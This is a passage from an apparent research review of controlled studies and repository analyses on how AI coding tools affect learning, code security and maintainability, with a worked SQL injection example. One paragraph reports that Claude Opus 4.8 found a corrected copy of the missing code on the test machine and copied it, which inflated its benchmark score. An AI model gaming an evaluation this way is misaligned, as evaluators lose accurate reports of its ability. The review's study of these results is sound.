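In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with ordinary AI tools scored higher on a test taken without AI, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. However, students again chose how to use it.

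The effect of AI may also depend on prior knowledge. *AI Meets the Classroom* (2024), which covers a field study and two laboratory experiments, reports that AI helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less. If the same is true of programmers, AI is most likely to harm those who most need to learn.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents to be worse for learning than their chat assistant, because agents require even less work from the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea by having 54 computer science students build a web game, a variation on noughts and crosses, with one of two randomly assigned AI tools. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly. The other was a chatbot that had no access to the student's code and gave only generic snippets of up to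 five lines, so students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The agent users produced more accurate games in less time than the chatbot users but knew less about their code. When shown two snippets that did the same thing, agent users picked the one from their own program 59% of the time, not much better than guessing, while chatbot users did so 96% of the time. Agent users correctly identified what a piece of their code was for 63% of the time, compared with 86% for chatbot users. The two groups did about equally well (74% against 75%) at predicting how the game would behave if the code changed. The agent users seem to have understood what their game did without knowing much about how the code did it.

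Next, both groups had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent users did about as well as the others. Balepur and colleagues conclude that having better code to build on offset the agent users' weaker understanding of it. Because everyone had some AI help, the study cannot show how either group would have compared with people working without AI.

In the same study, agent users who approved changes file by file scored 78% on the comprehension questions, against 62% for those who let changes through automatically. The first group had also scored higher on a web programming test before they started (71% against 60%), so some of their advantage probably came from what they already knew. They still scored below the average of the chatbot users, so reading an agent's changes may be a poor substitute for writing the code.

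*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) did include work without AI. Its 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant. The experimenter then planted bugs in both programs, and in a third that the participant had never seen, and asked the participant to find them.

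| Code | Bugs found | Estimated time per bug |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 32.5 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 41.6 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 87.2 seconds |

Working with AI therefore made people quite familiar with the code, though less so than writing it themselves. It also cut the average writing time from about 25 minutes to under 15. Searching for bugs took only half a minute longer, so AI saved time overall on programs this small. However, each participant's own two programs had four planted bugs apiece, and people missed about one more bug for every three programs they had written with AI than for every three they had written without it.

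The screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how people checked the code, so there is no clear sign that they used the time they saved to test it more thoroughly. One participant stopped as soon as the AI's code passed the tests and said, "That's a problem for my future self." Participants who kept more of the AI's lines and pasted more of the task description into their prompts were slower to find bugs. As in the other studies, participants weren't assigned to work this way, so these habits may not have caused the difference.

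### From one hour to a career

The Trio trial shows that AI can reduce what people learn from a task. It is much weaker evidence that engineers who use AI for years will end up less skilled. Its quiz came immediately after the task, and Shen and Tamkin note that skills normally develop over months or years. They also note that participants had less reason to learn Trio than someone who needed it for a job. Engineers who learn little about a library the first time they use it may learn it later, when they hit a problem that AI can't solve. Or they may learn little about every new library, so that the small losses add up. A one-hour experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, and Bergh and Vassar's two-day follow-up is also far too short.

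Coding experience does not seem to have protected participants in the Trio trial. Those who used AI scored lower on average at every level of experience, though some of those groups were very small. This is still evidence about learning new skills, since even the experienced engineers were learning Trio from scratch.

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on skill atrophy in experienced engineers. Maier and colleagues list the possible deskilling of experienced developers among the questions that still need long-term studies. Oertel and colleagues found that participants with more years of professional experience took slightly longer to find each bug, after adjusting for self-rated coding ability. But this result compares different people at a single moment, so it does not show that anyone's ability had declined.

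A real test of skill atrophy would require some engineers to work without AI for several months. METR struggled to find developers who would give it up for even half of their tasks, which suggests that few would agree to this. For now, the evidence of atrophy in software engineering is mainly engineers' own accounts, and it is hard to tell from these whether they have lost ability or confidence.

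### Whether programmers still need these skills

All this would matter less if programmers no longer needed to write code by hand. One student in Balepur and colleagues' study asked, "What's the point of learning all this", when AI could build the program. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They expect low-level skills such as remembering syntax to become less important. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz because programmers can quickly fix syntax errors by asking an AI or searching the web, so the 17-point gap doesn't measure how well people remember syntax.

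The study tested debugging, code reading and conceptual understanding because people need these skills to tell when AI-written code is wrong and work out why. Relying on AI may weaken the same skills, a problem known as the paradox of supervision. The large gap on debugging questions is therefore worrying, even if nobody writes a Trio program by hand again.

The answer is convincing only as long as people do the checking. The quiz allowed no AI, whereas an engineer at work can use another model to look for bugs, and better models will catch more of them. People may then need less detailed knowledge of each library and more ability to judge whether a design makes sense or whether tests cover the cases that matter. None of these experiments measured this judgement. None trained one group of engineers with AI and another without, gave both groups the same modern tools, and counted how many of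 an agent's mistakes each group caught.

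## Controlled tests of AI-written code: bugs, security flaws and upkeep

If relying on AI makes people worse at checking code, the quality of the code before anyone checks it matters more. Researchers measure that quality by giving models the same programming tasks under the same conditions. They check correctness with tests the model can't see while it works. To check security, they attack the running program with a known exploit (a working method of attack) or use a scanner, which searches the code for suspicious patterns. To assess maintainability, they ask experts whether they would accept the code, or have someone else modify it later and measure how well that goes.

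Methods that check security only by reading the code are easier to fool than real attacks. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took many of their tasks from an existing collection. Their security experts found that a program could sometimes pass that collection's security tests just by containing the right comment. They rewrote the tests so that each one carries out an attack and checks whether it works.

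### Code that passes its tests and is still unsafe

Suppose an online shop wants a page where customers can look up the balance on a gift card. An AI tool writes this line, which builds a database query from whatever the customer types:

`query = "SELECT code, balance FROM cards WHERE code = '" + typed + "'"`

If the customer types GIFT123, the database looks up the card with that code. The shop's tests try a valid card, an empty card and a code that doesn't exist, and the page gives the right answer each time. Then someone types `x' OR '1'='1`. The quotation mark after the x ends the code early, and the database reads the rest as part of the query:

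`SELECT code, balance FROM cards WHERE code = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

Since 1 always equals 1, every card matches, and the page lists the codes and balances of all the gift cards the shop has sold. This attack is called SQL injection. The standard defence is to send the customer's text to the database separately from the query, so that the database never runs it as instructions.

The safe and unsafe versions give the same answer for every code an honest customer would type, so a test reveals the flaw only if its author has thought of the attack.

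Coding agents make similar mistakes even when they test their own work. Wu and colleagues describe how Kimi-K3, a Chinese model, rebuilt a missing part of a Java program that imports files from users. It read eleven other files, wrote a 207-line replacement, and ran 33 of its own checks, fixing a bug in the process. The result passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests. The function Kimi-K3 used to read the files also creates any software object that a file names, which an attacker can exploit. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, given the same task, used a restricted version of the function and passed both sets of tests.

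Code that gives correct results can still have security flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from the web framework Django in which an agent running Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a password check that returned immediately when there was no usable password to compare. The original developers had made the program do extra work in that case so that every login attempt took about the same time. Without that delay, an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames exist.

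### Scoring function and security together

The early security studies tested much simpler tools, built on models that are now many generations old. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot complete code where a careless continuation would create a security flaw, and about 40% of the completions were vulnerable, according to Wu and colleagues. In a later experiment by Perry and colleagues, participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

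Newer benchmarks count a program as secure only if it also works, since a program that does nothing would otherwise count as secure. *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing 392 backends, the parts of web applications that run on servers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote a correct program 62% of the time. *BaxBench* reports successful attacks on about half of each model's correct programs, on average.

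Zhao and colleagues built a harder benchmark, SusVibes, from real projects. They made each of its 186 tasks in the same way:

1. They found a change in which a project's developers had fixed a security hole.
2. They went back to the version before the fix and removed the vulnerable feature.
3. They asked an agent to write the feature from a description of what it should do, which didn't mention the hole.
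4. They ran the project's tests of the feature, then the tests that check whether the hole is closed.

Claude 4 Sonnet with SWE-agent solved the most tasks of any model and agent combination. Its code worked for 57% of tasks and was also secure for 11.8% of tasks, so about four in five of its working solutions were open to attack.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. Endor Labs, which sells security tools for AI-written code, regularly runs new models on an extended set of SusVibes tasks. The table shows its results for Anthropic's models in Claude Code. The first five rows come from Compagna (2026), *Recall, not reasoning*, and the rest from Compagna (2026), *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*. The last column is the share of working solutions that were also secure.

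| Model | Tested | Working | Working and secure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | by September 2026 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
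| Claude Opus 5 | by September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Security at first improved much more slowly than correctness. Between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, the share of tasks with working code rose by 33 percentage points, but the share with working and secure code rose by less than 5. Working code was no more likely to be secure than before. Since then, security has improved faster than correctness, partly because correctness had less room to improve. The share of tasks with working code has risen by 9 points, and the share with working and secure code by 27. More than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions were still insecure.

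OpenAI's models show a less steady trend. In OpenAI's Codex agent, about 35% of GPT-5.4's working solutions were secure in March 2026. The September comparison in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) put the figure at 30% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42% for GPT-6 Astra. Endor Labs also changed its scoring during the year and planned to move to a revised set of tasks, so small differences between the earlier and later results may not mean much.

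### How far to trust the scores

Models may have seen the answers, because the projects and their security fixes are public. Endor Labs checks for this and doesn't count solutions that an agent copied or remembered. In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 found a corrected version of the missing code elsewhere on the test machine and copied it exactly. After stricter checks and a correction to the scoring, the model's score for working and secure code in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. A remembered fix is still safe code, but it is little help with new software, for which no fix exists yet.

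Memorized code can also worsen a model's results. Wu's experts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code, including the security flaw. The surrounding software matters too. In *Claude Fable 5, take two*, Compagna (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored 19.6% in Claude Code, where it often ran out of time, and 29% in the code editor Cursor.

Accounts of these benchmarks often leave out the human score. Every SusVibes task comes from a place where a human developer left a security hole, so the original human code would score zero. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* also consists of known vulnerabilities. Both benchmarks measure how often AI avoids mistakes that people have already made. They can't show whether AI writes less secure code than people do, or what share of ordinary AI-written code is unsafe.

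Ong and Vikati (2026) found better security on a more ordinary task. They had Claude Code and Codex build the same web application, with logins, file uploads and search, and ran 33 attacks against it. Both agents scored 92% to 96% with FastAPI, a framework that supplies some protections automatically, and 73% to 75% with Next.js. These scores are higher than Fable 5.1's 37% on SusVibes partly because SusVibes requires a solution to pass every security test for its task. A score of 75% here would still leave about eight of the 33 attacks working.

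### What agents overlook

Wu and colleagues tested six agents in the autumn of 2026 on 450 tasks in seven programming languages, without mentioning security to them. The agents wrote working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the code was also secure for only 16% to 25% of all tasks, with Claude Fable 5 at the top.

The agents did best on flaws that a programmer can prevent with a local check in the code, such as making sure that data fits in the memory set aside for it, but only 34% of those attempts produced code that was both working and secure. They almost never succeeded (0.7%) when the defence depended on a rule that the instructions left out, such as which data a page must not reveal. Some of those failures might not be the model's fault, since a human engineer might also need to ask who is allowed to see what. But the agents in these tests worked alone and had nobody to ask, and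 a vibe coder may not realise that such rules need to be decided.

When Wu and colleagues added one sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 25% to 46%, and almost as much of its code worked as before. Two other models gained about as much, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely improved. In the older SusVibes experiments, telling Claude 4 Sonnet exactly which type of flaw to avoid raised its score only from 11.8% to 15.1%. Newer models may be able to write more secure code than they do by default. Training may also help, since *SecureVibe* (2026) reports that agents trained on security tasks wrote more secure and more correct code.

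In Endor Labs' test, Fable 5.1 produced 156 working solutions, of which 67 were secure. The functional tests didn't show which ones, so someone still has to find the unsafe solutions. Haynes estimates that reading all 156 would cost about $7,800, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, compared with $672 to generate them. A second model could do some of that reading, because different agents tend to avoid different flaws. At least one of Wu's six agents wrote working and secure code for 44% of the tasks, although no single agent did so for more than 25%.

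### What project maintainers would merge

Code that passes its tests can be rejected for reasons other than security. METR (2026) asked project maintainers whether they would merge AI-written changes into their projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark on which models had already come close to the human baseline. Its automatic grader accepts a change if the project's tests pass.

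METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects: scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the automatic grader. These changes came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI.

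The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human changes, even though each had once been good enough to merge. They rated about 85% of these changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being acceptable, so many rejections were probably over finishing touches that maintainers disagree about. METR therefore treats 68% as the highest score to expect, so a model whose changes the maintainers merged 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

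The maintainers would have merged roughly a third to a half of the AI changes that passed the automatic grader. METR concludes that, even after the adjustment, about half of those changes were not fit to merge. The models' adjusted scores averaged 24 percentage points below their scores from the grader (standard error 2.7), a gap too large to be due to chance.

Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes didn't properly fix the problem, even though they passed the tests. Others fixed it but broke something else. The mildest objection was to code quality, such as code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of acceptable changes barely rose, but working code that maintainers rejected only for its quality replaced many of the outright failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did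 substantially worse on quality than Anthropic's models.

The comparison was unfair to AI in one important way, because the human changes had gone through review before the projects merged them, whereas each model had a single attempt and no feedback. Agents, like people, will often shorten their code if a maintainer asks. METR says it is not claiming that agents can't write acceptable changes. On the other hand, the maintainers ignored missing tests, which might normally lead them to reject a change, and the tasks were small, with human solutions changing about 17 lines on average.

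METR also found weak signs that the maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than the test scores, by about 10 percentage points a year. That difference was much smaller, and no longer statistically significant, when METR counted only models that were the best available at release. The gap between passing tests and being fit to merge is well supported for models up to late 2025, but its size for current models is unknown.

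### When another developer takes over the code

A maintainer's verdict is still a prediction that code will cause trouble later. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, tested this directly by having other developers build on code written with and without AI. Their experiment is the best evidence against the claim that AI makes code harder to maintain. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and ran in two phases:

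1. Participants added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes. Of the valid solutions, 39 came from people who used AI and 37 from people who did not.
2. New participants each received one of these solutions, chosen at random, and extended the feature without AI. Forty built on code written with AI and 35 on code written without it.

Borg and colleagues measured maintainability mainly by the second group's speed, reasoning that clear code takes less time to change. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for the others. A difference this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.56), and the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The researchers also found no significant difference in the quality of the finished code, measured with CodeHealth, an automatic score that falls when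 code has features known to make it hard to follow.

The experiment rules out a very large harm but not a moderate one. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they would need 128 people in the second phase for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. With 75, they had about a 57% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17% chance of detecting a small one. The confidence interval extends to an extra 38 minutes on top of 173, an increase of more than a fifth, which a company would notice.

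The design had other weaknesses that could have favoured either side. Participants in the first phase used AI if they liked working with it, and more of the AI users were beginners in Java. That imbalance would tend to make AI-assisted code look worse, so it can't easily explain the lack of a difference. In the second phase, only 75 of the 225 people assigned produced a working solution, and the analysis left out the rest. If confusing code had made some people give up, the completion times wouldn't show it. About half of all participants worked in more than one sitting, and many of them had to estimate their times.

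Borg and colleagues collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025, when most of the AI users had Copilot or ChatGPT and none handed the whole task to an agent. They probably read and shaped more of their code than people who use agents do now. One early sign of what might change was the size of some solutions. Four AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, one of them over 10,000, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The two largest solutions also had the two highest CodeHealth scores, because the score is an average across the code and doesn't fall just because there is more of it. A developer might still find it harder to locate a mistake in a very large solution with a high score than in a small one with a lower score.

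### Agents that build on agents' code

Two experiments from 2026 tested code by newer agents, but had an agent rather than a person take it over. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from real projects and had an agent write replacements. They kept only those that passed the same tests as the human originals. The same agent then had to solve a further problem, starting once from the human code and once from its own.

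Patel and colleagues tested four models on four benchmarks. The agents solved fewer problems when starting from agent-written code than from human-written code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, and did equally well or better in the other four. The paper highlights a drop of 13.1 percentage points, which is the largest of the 16. The average drop for bug fixes was about 4 points. When an agent succeeded with only one of the two versions of the starting code, it was the human version 64% of the time.

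Common measures of complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of a problem were small changes in how the agent's code handled errors and unexpected input, which the original tests hadn't covered. The models may also have worked more easily with the human code because it was in their training data.

A second experiment suggests that most of the problem comes from bugs rather than from code that is hard to work with. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents sequences of three changes to make to real Python projects. For each later change, they ran the agent once on code with the developers' earlier changes and once on code with its own. Across 1,996 pairs of runs, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they worked from their own code (confidence interval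 4.1 to 7.2).

Two-thirds of the agent-written starting points already failed a hidden test from an earlier change. When Pan and colleagues included only starting points that passed all the earlier tests, and excluded tasks the agent had already solved by accident, the disadvantage disappeared. Agents then did 2.7 points better from their own code, with a confidence interval from 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better. This agrees with *Echoes of AI*, which also used only code that had passed its tests, but partly conflicts with Patel and colleagues' result. Patel's tasks included longer changes to larger professional projects, while half of Pan's projects had fewer than about 1,750 lines of Python. Messy code may therefore matter more in large projects.

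In Pan's experiment, an agent never saw the tests it had failed, and nobody reviewed its work before it moved on. A real team would usually add tests with each change and rerun them before the next one, which should catch some of these bugs. It would also have a person or another program review the change. The experiment shows what happens when agents keep working unsupervised, and the harm in a well-run project could be much smaller.

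It could also be higher, because three changes is a small sample and technical debt can take years to cause problems. The developers in Borg's study inherited a single feature and spent a few hours on it. Nobody has run a controlled experiment in which teams maintain AI-written and human-written versions of the same large product for several years.

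## What public code repositories show after AI tools arrive

Nobody has run a long maintenance experiment, but public repositories on GitHub partly fill that gap. A repository holds a project's code and its history of commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a date and an author. Researchers can see what an agent added in March and who changed it in June, but they can't control who uses AI or for which tasks. This evidence is closer to real work than a laboratory test, but weaker on cause and effect.

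### How researchers identify AI-written code

Code doesn't show whether a person or an AI tool wrote it, so researchers look for traces in the project's history. Commits made with Claude often carry an Anthropic email address or list Claude as co-author. Codex works on branches (separate working copies of the code) whose names begin with "codex/". Researchers also look for settings files, such as .cursorrules, which holds a project's instructions for Cursor. These files show that somebody set up the tool, but not which code it wrote.

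Code attributed to an agent may still be partly written by people. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) inspected 325 merged pull requests that a widely used dataset attributes to agents. The agent made all the substantive changes in 67% of them. People made some of the changes in 22% and all of them in 6%, and the history of the rest was unclear.

Unlabeled AI code is probably a more serious problem. Researchers usually count code as human if they find no sign of AI. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), for example, defines human-authored pull requests as those without detectable agent involvement. But code pasted from a chatbot leaves no trace, and line completion often leaves none either. Suppose AI-written code has 20 flaws per thousand lines and human code has 10, but AI wrote 30% of the code that researchers count as human. The comparison group then has 13 flaws per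 thousand lines, so AI code appears to have about 50% more flaws than human code instead of twice as many. If AI code were better than human code, the same mixing would hide part of its advantage.

Researchers measure flaws by counting the warnings from static analysis, which scans code for known bad patterns. SonarQube, a common static analysis tool, also calculates a complexity score that estimates how hard code is to follow. Each branch or loop raises the score, and raises it more if it sits inside another. Static analysis raises false alarms and mostly misses flaws in a program's overall design. A project's total warnings also tend to grow with its size, even if the code is no worse line for line.

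### Flaws in AI-written commits

The largest count of this kind is by Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. They collected about 302,600 commits with traces of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The commits came from 6,299 repositories that at least 100 GitHub users had starred, a rough sign of popularity, and changed code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Liu and colleagues processed each commit in the same way:

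1. They ran static analysis on the affected files as they stood just before the commit and just after it.
2. They matched the two sets of warnings, so that an old warning that had moved a few lines would not look new.
3. They counted an unmatched warning as introduced by the commit only if it was on a line that the commit had changed.
4. They searched the latest version of the project for the same warning, using its type and the surrounding code, because line numbers shift over time.

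Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 86% of the warnings pointed to real problems. The tracing in the last step was right about 85% of the time. If someone deleted or completely rewrote a file, its warnings counted as resolved even though nobody had set out to fix them.

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one warning. There were three kinds:

| Kind | Warnings | Share of total | Commits affected | Most common example |
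|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells (harder to understand or change) | 432,748 | 89.3% | 25,740 | Error handling that catches every error, which can hide problems |
| Correctness | 28,931 | 6.0% | 1,650 | Use of a name that the program never defined |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% | 5,142 | File paths that an attacker might be able to manipulate |

Only about 1 commit in 180 produced correctness warnings, and those commits averaged more than 17 warnings each. Some of the warnings flagged real bugs that reached popular software. In firecrawl, a project with more than 98,000 stars, Devin wrote a line that used "cache" without defining it, so that part of the program crashed whenever it ran. The maintainer fixed the bug 42 days later.

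The share of commits with at least one warning ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, with Devin, Cursor and Claude in between. Claude had the most warnings per commit (1.95) and Devin the fewest (0.89). Because the two measures rank the tools differently and neither adjusts for commit size or type of work, they are a poor guide to which assistant writes the cleanest code.

AI-written commits removed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they added (432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they removed. The near balance in code smells is somewhat uncertain because a warning that disappeared counted as fixed even if the commit hadn't changed that line. An old warning that had only moved a long way down the file could therefore count as a fix.

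Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the warnings they could trace were still present in the latest version of the project. The share was almost the same for warnings more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%). If older and newer commits are otherwise similar, most of the warnings that go away do so within a few months, and warnings that last longer tend to stay.

The study has no human comparison group, so these figures can't show whether AI-written code is worse than human code. Liu and colleagues left one out because they could not reliably separate purely human commits from those with unlabelled AI help. Earlier research found that code smells in human-written code also last a long time, so 22.7% could be higher than, lower than or similar to the figure for human code.

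### Projects before and after they adopt AI

Studies of adoption compare projects that adopted a tool with projects that didn't. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), He, Miller and colleagues found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor settings file between January 2024 and March 2025, and used the file's date as the date of adoption. They estimated each project's likelihood of adopting Cursor from its age and its activity in earlier months, then matched each adopter with up to three non-adopters that had a similar likelihood and the same main programming language. They used difference-in-differences to estimate the effect of adoption.

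Matching only accounts for differences that researchers can see. As with the Claude Code adopters that Quispe and Xu followed, developers may have written more code and adopted the new tool because they were starting a new project.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as expected and made 55% more commits. After two months, neither figure was detectably higher than expected. The effects on quality lasted longer. On average after adoption, their code had 30% more warnings and 42% higher complexity than expected. (The paper's discussion gives the complexity figure as 25%, but its results show 42%.) Duplicated code rose by 7%, which could easily be due to chance.

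Most of the extra warnings seem to have come from having more code. When He and colleagues used another model to account for each project's size and pace, Cursor had no separate effect on warnings, though complexity was still 9% higher. In a sample of warnings from the adopters, which had no comparison group, the largest increases were in naming, leftover code, complexity and style. Security warnings in that sample rose from 1.8 to 3.8 per project per month.

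The findings on quality also depend on the statistical method. An alternative method, which analyses each month's adopters separately, estimated that warnings were 10% lower and complexity 4% lower after adoption, but neither change was statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that the monthly groups may have been too small for this method to detect a real effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 95% confidence intervals implied by the standard errors (−30% to +14% for warnings and −23% to +20% for complexity) exclude the main estimates. A lasting rise in complexity is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

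It is also unclear why the gain in speed faded. Projects with more warnings and greater complexity later added code more slowly, as one would expect if technical debt was building up. But He and colleagues estimate that warnings would have to increase about fivefold, or complexity threefold, to cancel Cursor's benefit. They think many developers lost interest in the tool after early excitement. Output stayed higher in months when developers edited the Cursor settings file, a sign that they were still using it. However, a busy month would probably bring more edits of every kind.

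Unlabelled AI use affects this study too. At least 382 of the adopters had traces of other AI tools, and some of the comparison projects probably used AI as well. The results therefore describe the effect of adding Cursor to whatever AI help developers already had. The effects were somewhat larger in projects where Cursor was the only visible tool.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same design to coding agents, which most of the projects adopted in the spring and summer of 2025. They separated projects in which an agent was the first visible AI tool from projects that had already used an AI code editor such as Cursor. Asterisks mark the statistically significant changes:

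| Average change after adoption | Agent was the first visible AI tool (401 projects) | Already used an AI code editor (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36%* | +3% |
| Lines added | +77%* | −6% |
| Warnings | +18%* | +19% |
| Complexity | +35%* | +43%* |

Projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool added at least 49% more lines than expected for six months after adoption. The other projects made somewhat more commits than expected for about three months, then fell below the expected level.

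Agarwal and colleagues suggest that AI has diminishing returns, so a team already using an AI editor gains little speed from an agent but still ends up with more complex code. They may be right, but the evidence for the second group is weak. It had only 73 comparison projects, and its own projects were more popular than the first group's and handled many more pull requests, which could itself slow an agent down. Their code was also already more complex than expected two months before the first agent pull request, so the agents can't have caused all of the difference.

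Companies have better records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the private repositories of one software company, whose logs recorded which developers used Cursor or Claude Code each month. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, active developers were each opening 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

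The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to developers' own adoption and use of AI. They can't tell how much of the remaining increase AI caused, because it reached everyone at once. Two stricter methods gave smaller gains from adoption, about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. METR's 2025 trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in old, large projects.

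Unlike the Cursor adopters, the company kept its gains beyond two months. It had set a public target and paid for unlimited AI use, whereas open-source volunteers can drop a tool whenever they like. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but the measure could easily miss technical debt that builds up slowly.

### Upkeep after merging

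The common worry that AI-written code is disposable and soon needs replacing comes largely from GitClear, a company that sells software for analysing code. In *Coding on Copilot* (2024), GitClear examined about 153 million changed lines and reported that churn, which it defined as the share of lines reverted or updated within two weeks, rose as AI assistants spread. It has also reported rising duplication. GitClear tracked trends across years and did not compare AI-written code with human code, so other changes in how people program could explain its figures. Neither He and colleagues nor Agarwal and colleagues found a significant rise in duplication.

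Rahman and colleagues followed every line from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 repositories until the end of 2025, and compared agent code with human code in the same repository. With every pull request weighted equally, an agent's line was 17% less likely than a human line to be changed at any given time (95% confidence interval 7% to 25%). The difference was not significant when every line was weighted equally instead.

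The choice of weighting matters because a few pull requests are enormous. Rahman and colleagues describe a hypothetical project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and the others add ten lines each, which nobody changes. The share of human code that changed soon after merging is 91% if counted by line and 1% if counted by pull request.

Other studies differ on whether agents' code lasts longer than people's. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild*, found more churn in agents' code. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, found that developers changed agent-written files about half as often as human-written ones in the first month, though the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Bug fixes made up 12% of the changes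 to agent-written files and 17% of the changes to human-written ones, while new features made up 22% and 15% respectively.

People did most of the upkeep on the agents' files, making 83% of the later changes. Sawada and colleagues also warn that a file nobody changes isn't necessarily a good one. Developers may avoid changing it because they don't understand it, or the program may hardly use it.

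In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) reanalysed their own data in 88 ways to find out why such studies disagree. Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex work under closer human direction, and their code lasted as long as human code or longer in nearly all the analyses. The exceptions were some analyses that tracked blocks of code by line number.

The results for Devin, which works more independently, depended heavily on the method. When Rahman and colleagues treated each line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 analyses showed that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. But lines in the same project often change together, as when someone reformats a whole file. Once they allowed for this, only three of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random.

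How researchers sort commits also affects their conclusions about why people change the code. Some studies sort them by keywords, and a search for "auth", as in "authentication", also matches "Co-authored-by", the label that many AI tools leave. Language models did much better than keyword rules when checked against commits that people had sorted by hand. Xia and Miller, who relied mainly on keyword rules, found that agent code needed more bug fixing than human code, but Rahman and colleagues report that this result depends on how one classifies the changes.

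### Differences between agents

Pooling all agents can hide large differences between them. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, compared pull requests from five agents with human ones and checked for reverts in the 90 days after merging:

| Author | Followed by a revert | Median lines changed per pull request |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 96 |
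| People | 11.5% | 52 |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 14.5% | 61 |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people by more than chance would explain. The agents also differed more from one another than from people on several other measures. For example, possible passwords or access keys appeared in 3.3% of Claude Code's pull requests, 2.2% of people's and 0.5% of those from Codex and Cursor. Overall, 2.9% of the agents' pull requests contained a suspicious security pattern, compared with 4.6% of people's. These figures come from simple text searches, which wouldn't catch the subtler flaws that attacks on running programs expose.

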